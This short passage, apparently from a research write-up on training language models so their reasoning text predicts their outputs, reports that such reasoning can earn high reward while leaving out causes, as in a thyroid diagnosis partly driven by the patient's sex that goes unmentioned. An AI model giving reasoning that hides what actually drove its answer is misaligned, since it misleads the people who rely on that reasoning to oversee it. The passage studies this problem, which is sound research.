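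In the last two models, the text also influenced the output more after training, and the text and output agreed more often. But the reward depends on how well the text predicts the output, so reasoning can earn a high reward without naming every cause. In the thyroid example, the reasoning can lead clearly to the diagnosis without mentioning that the patient's sex helped determine it.
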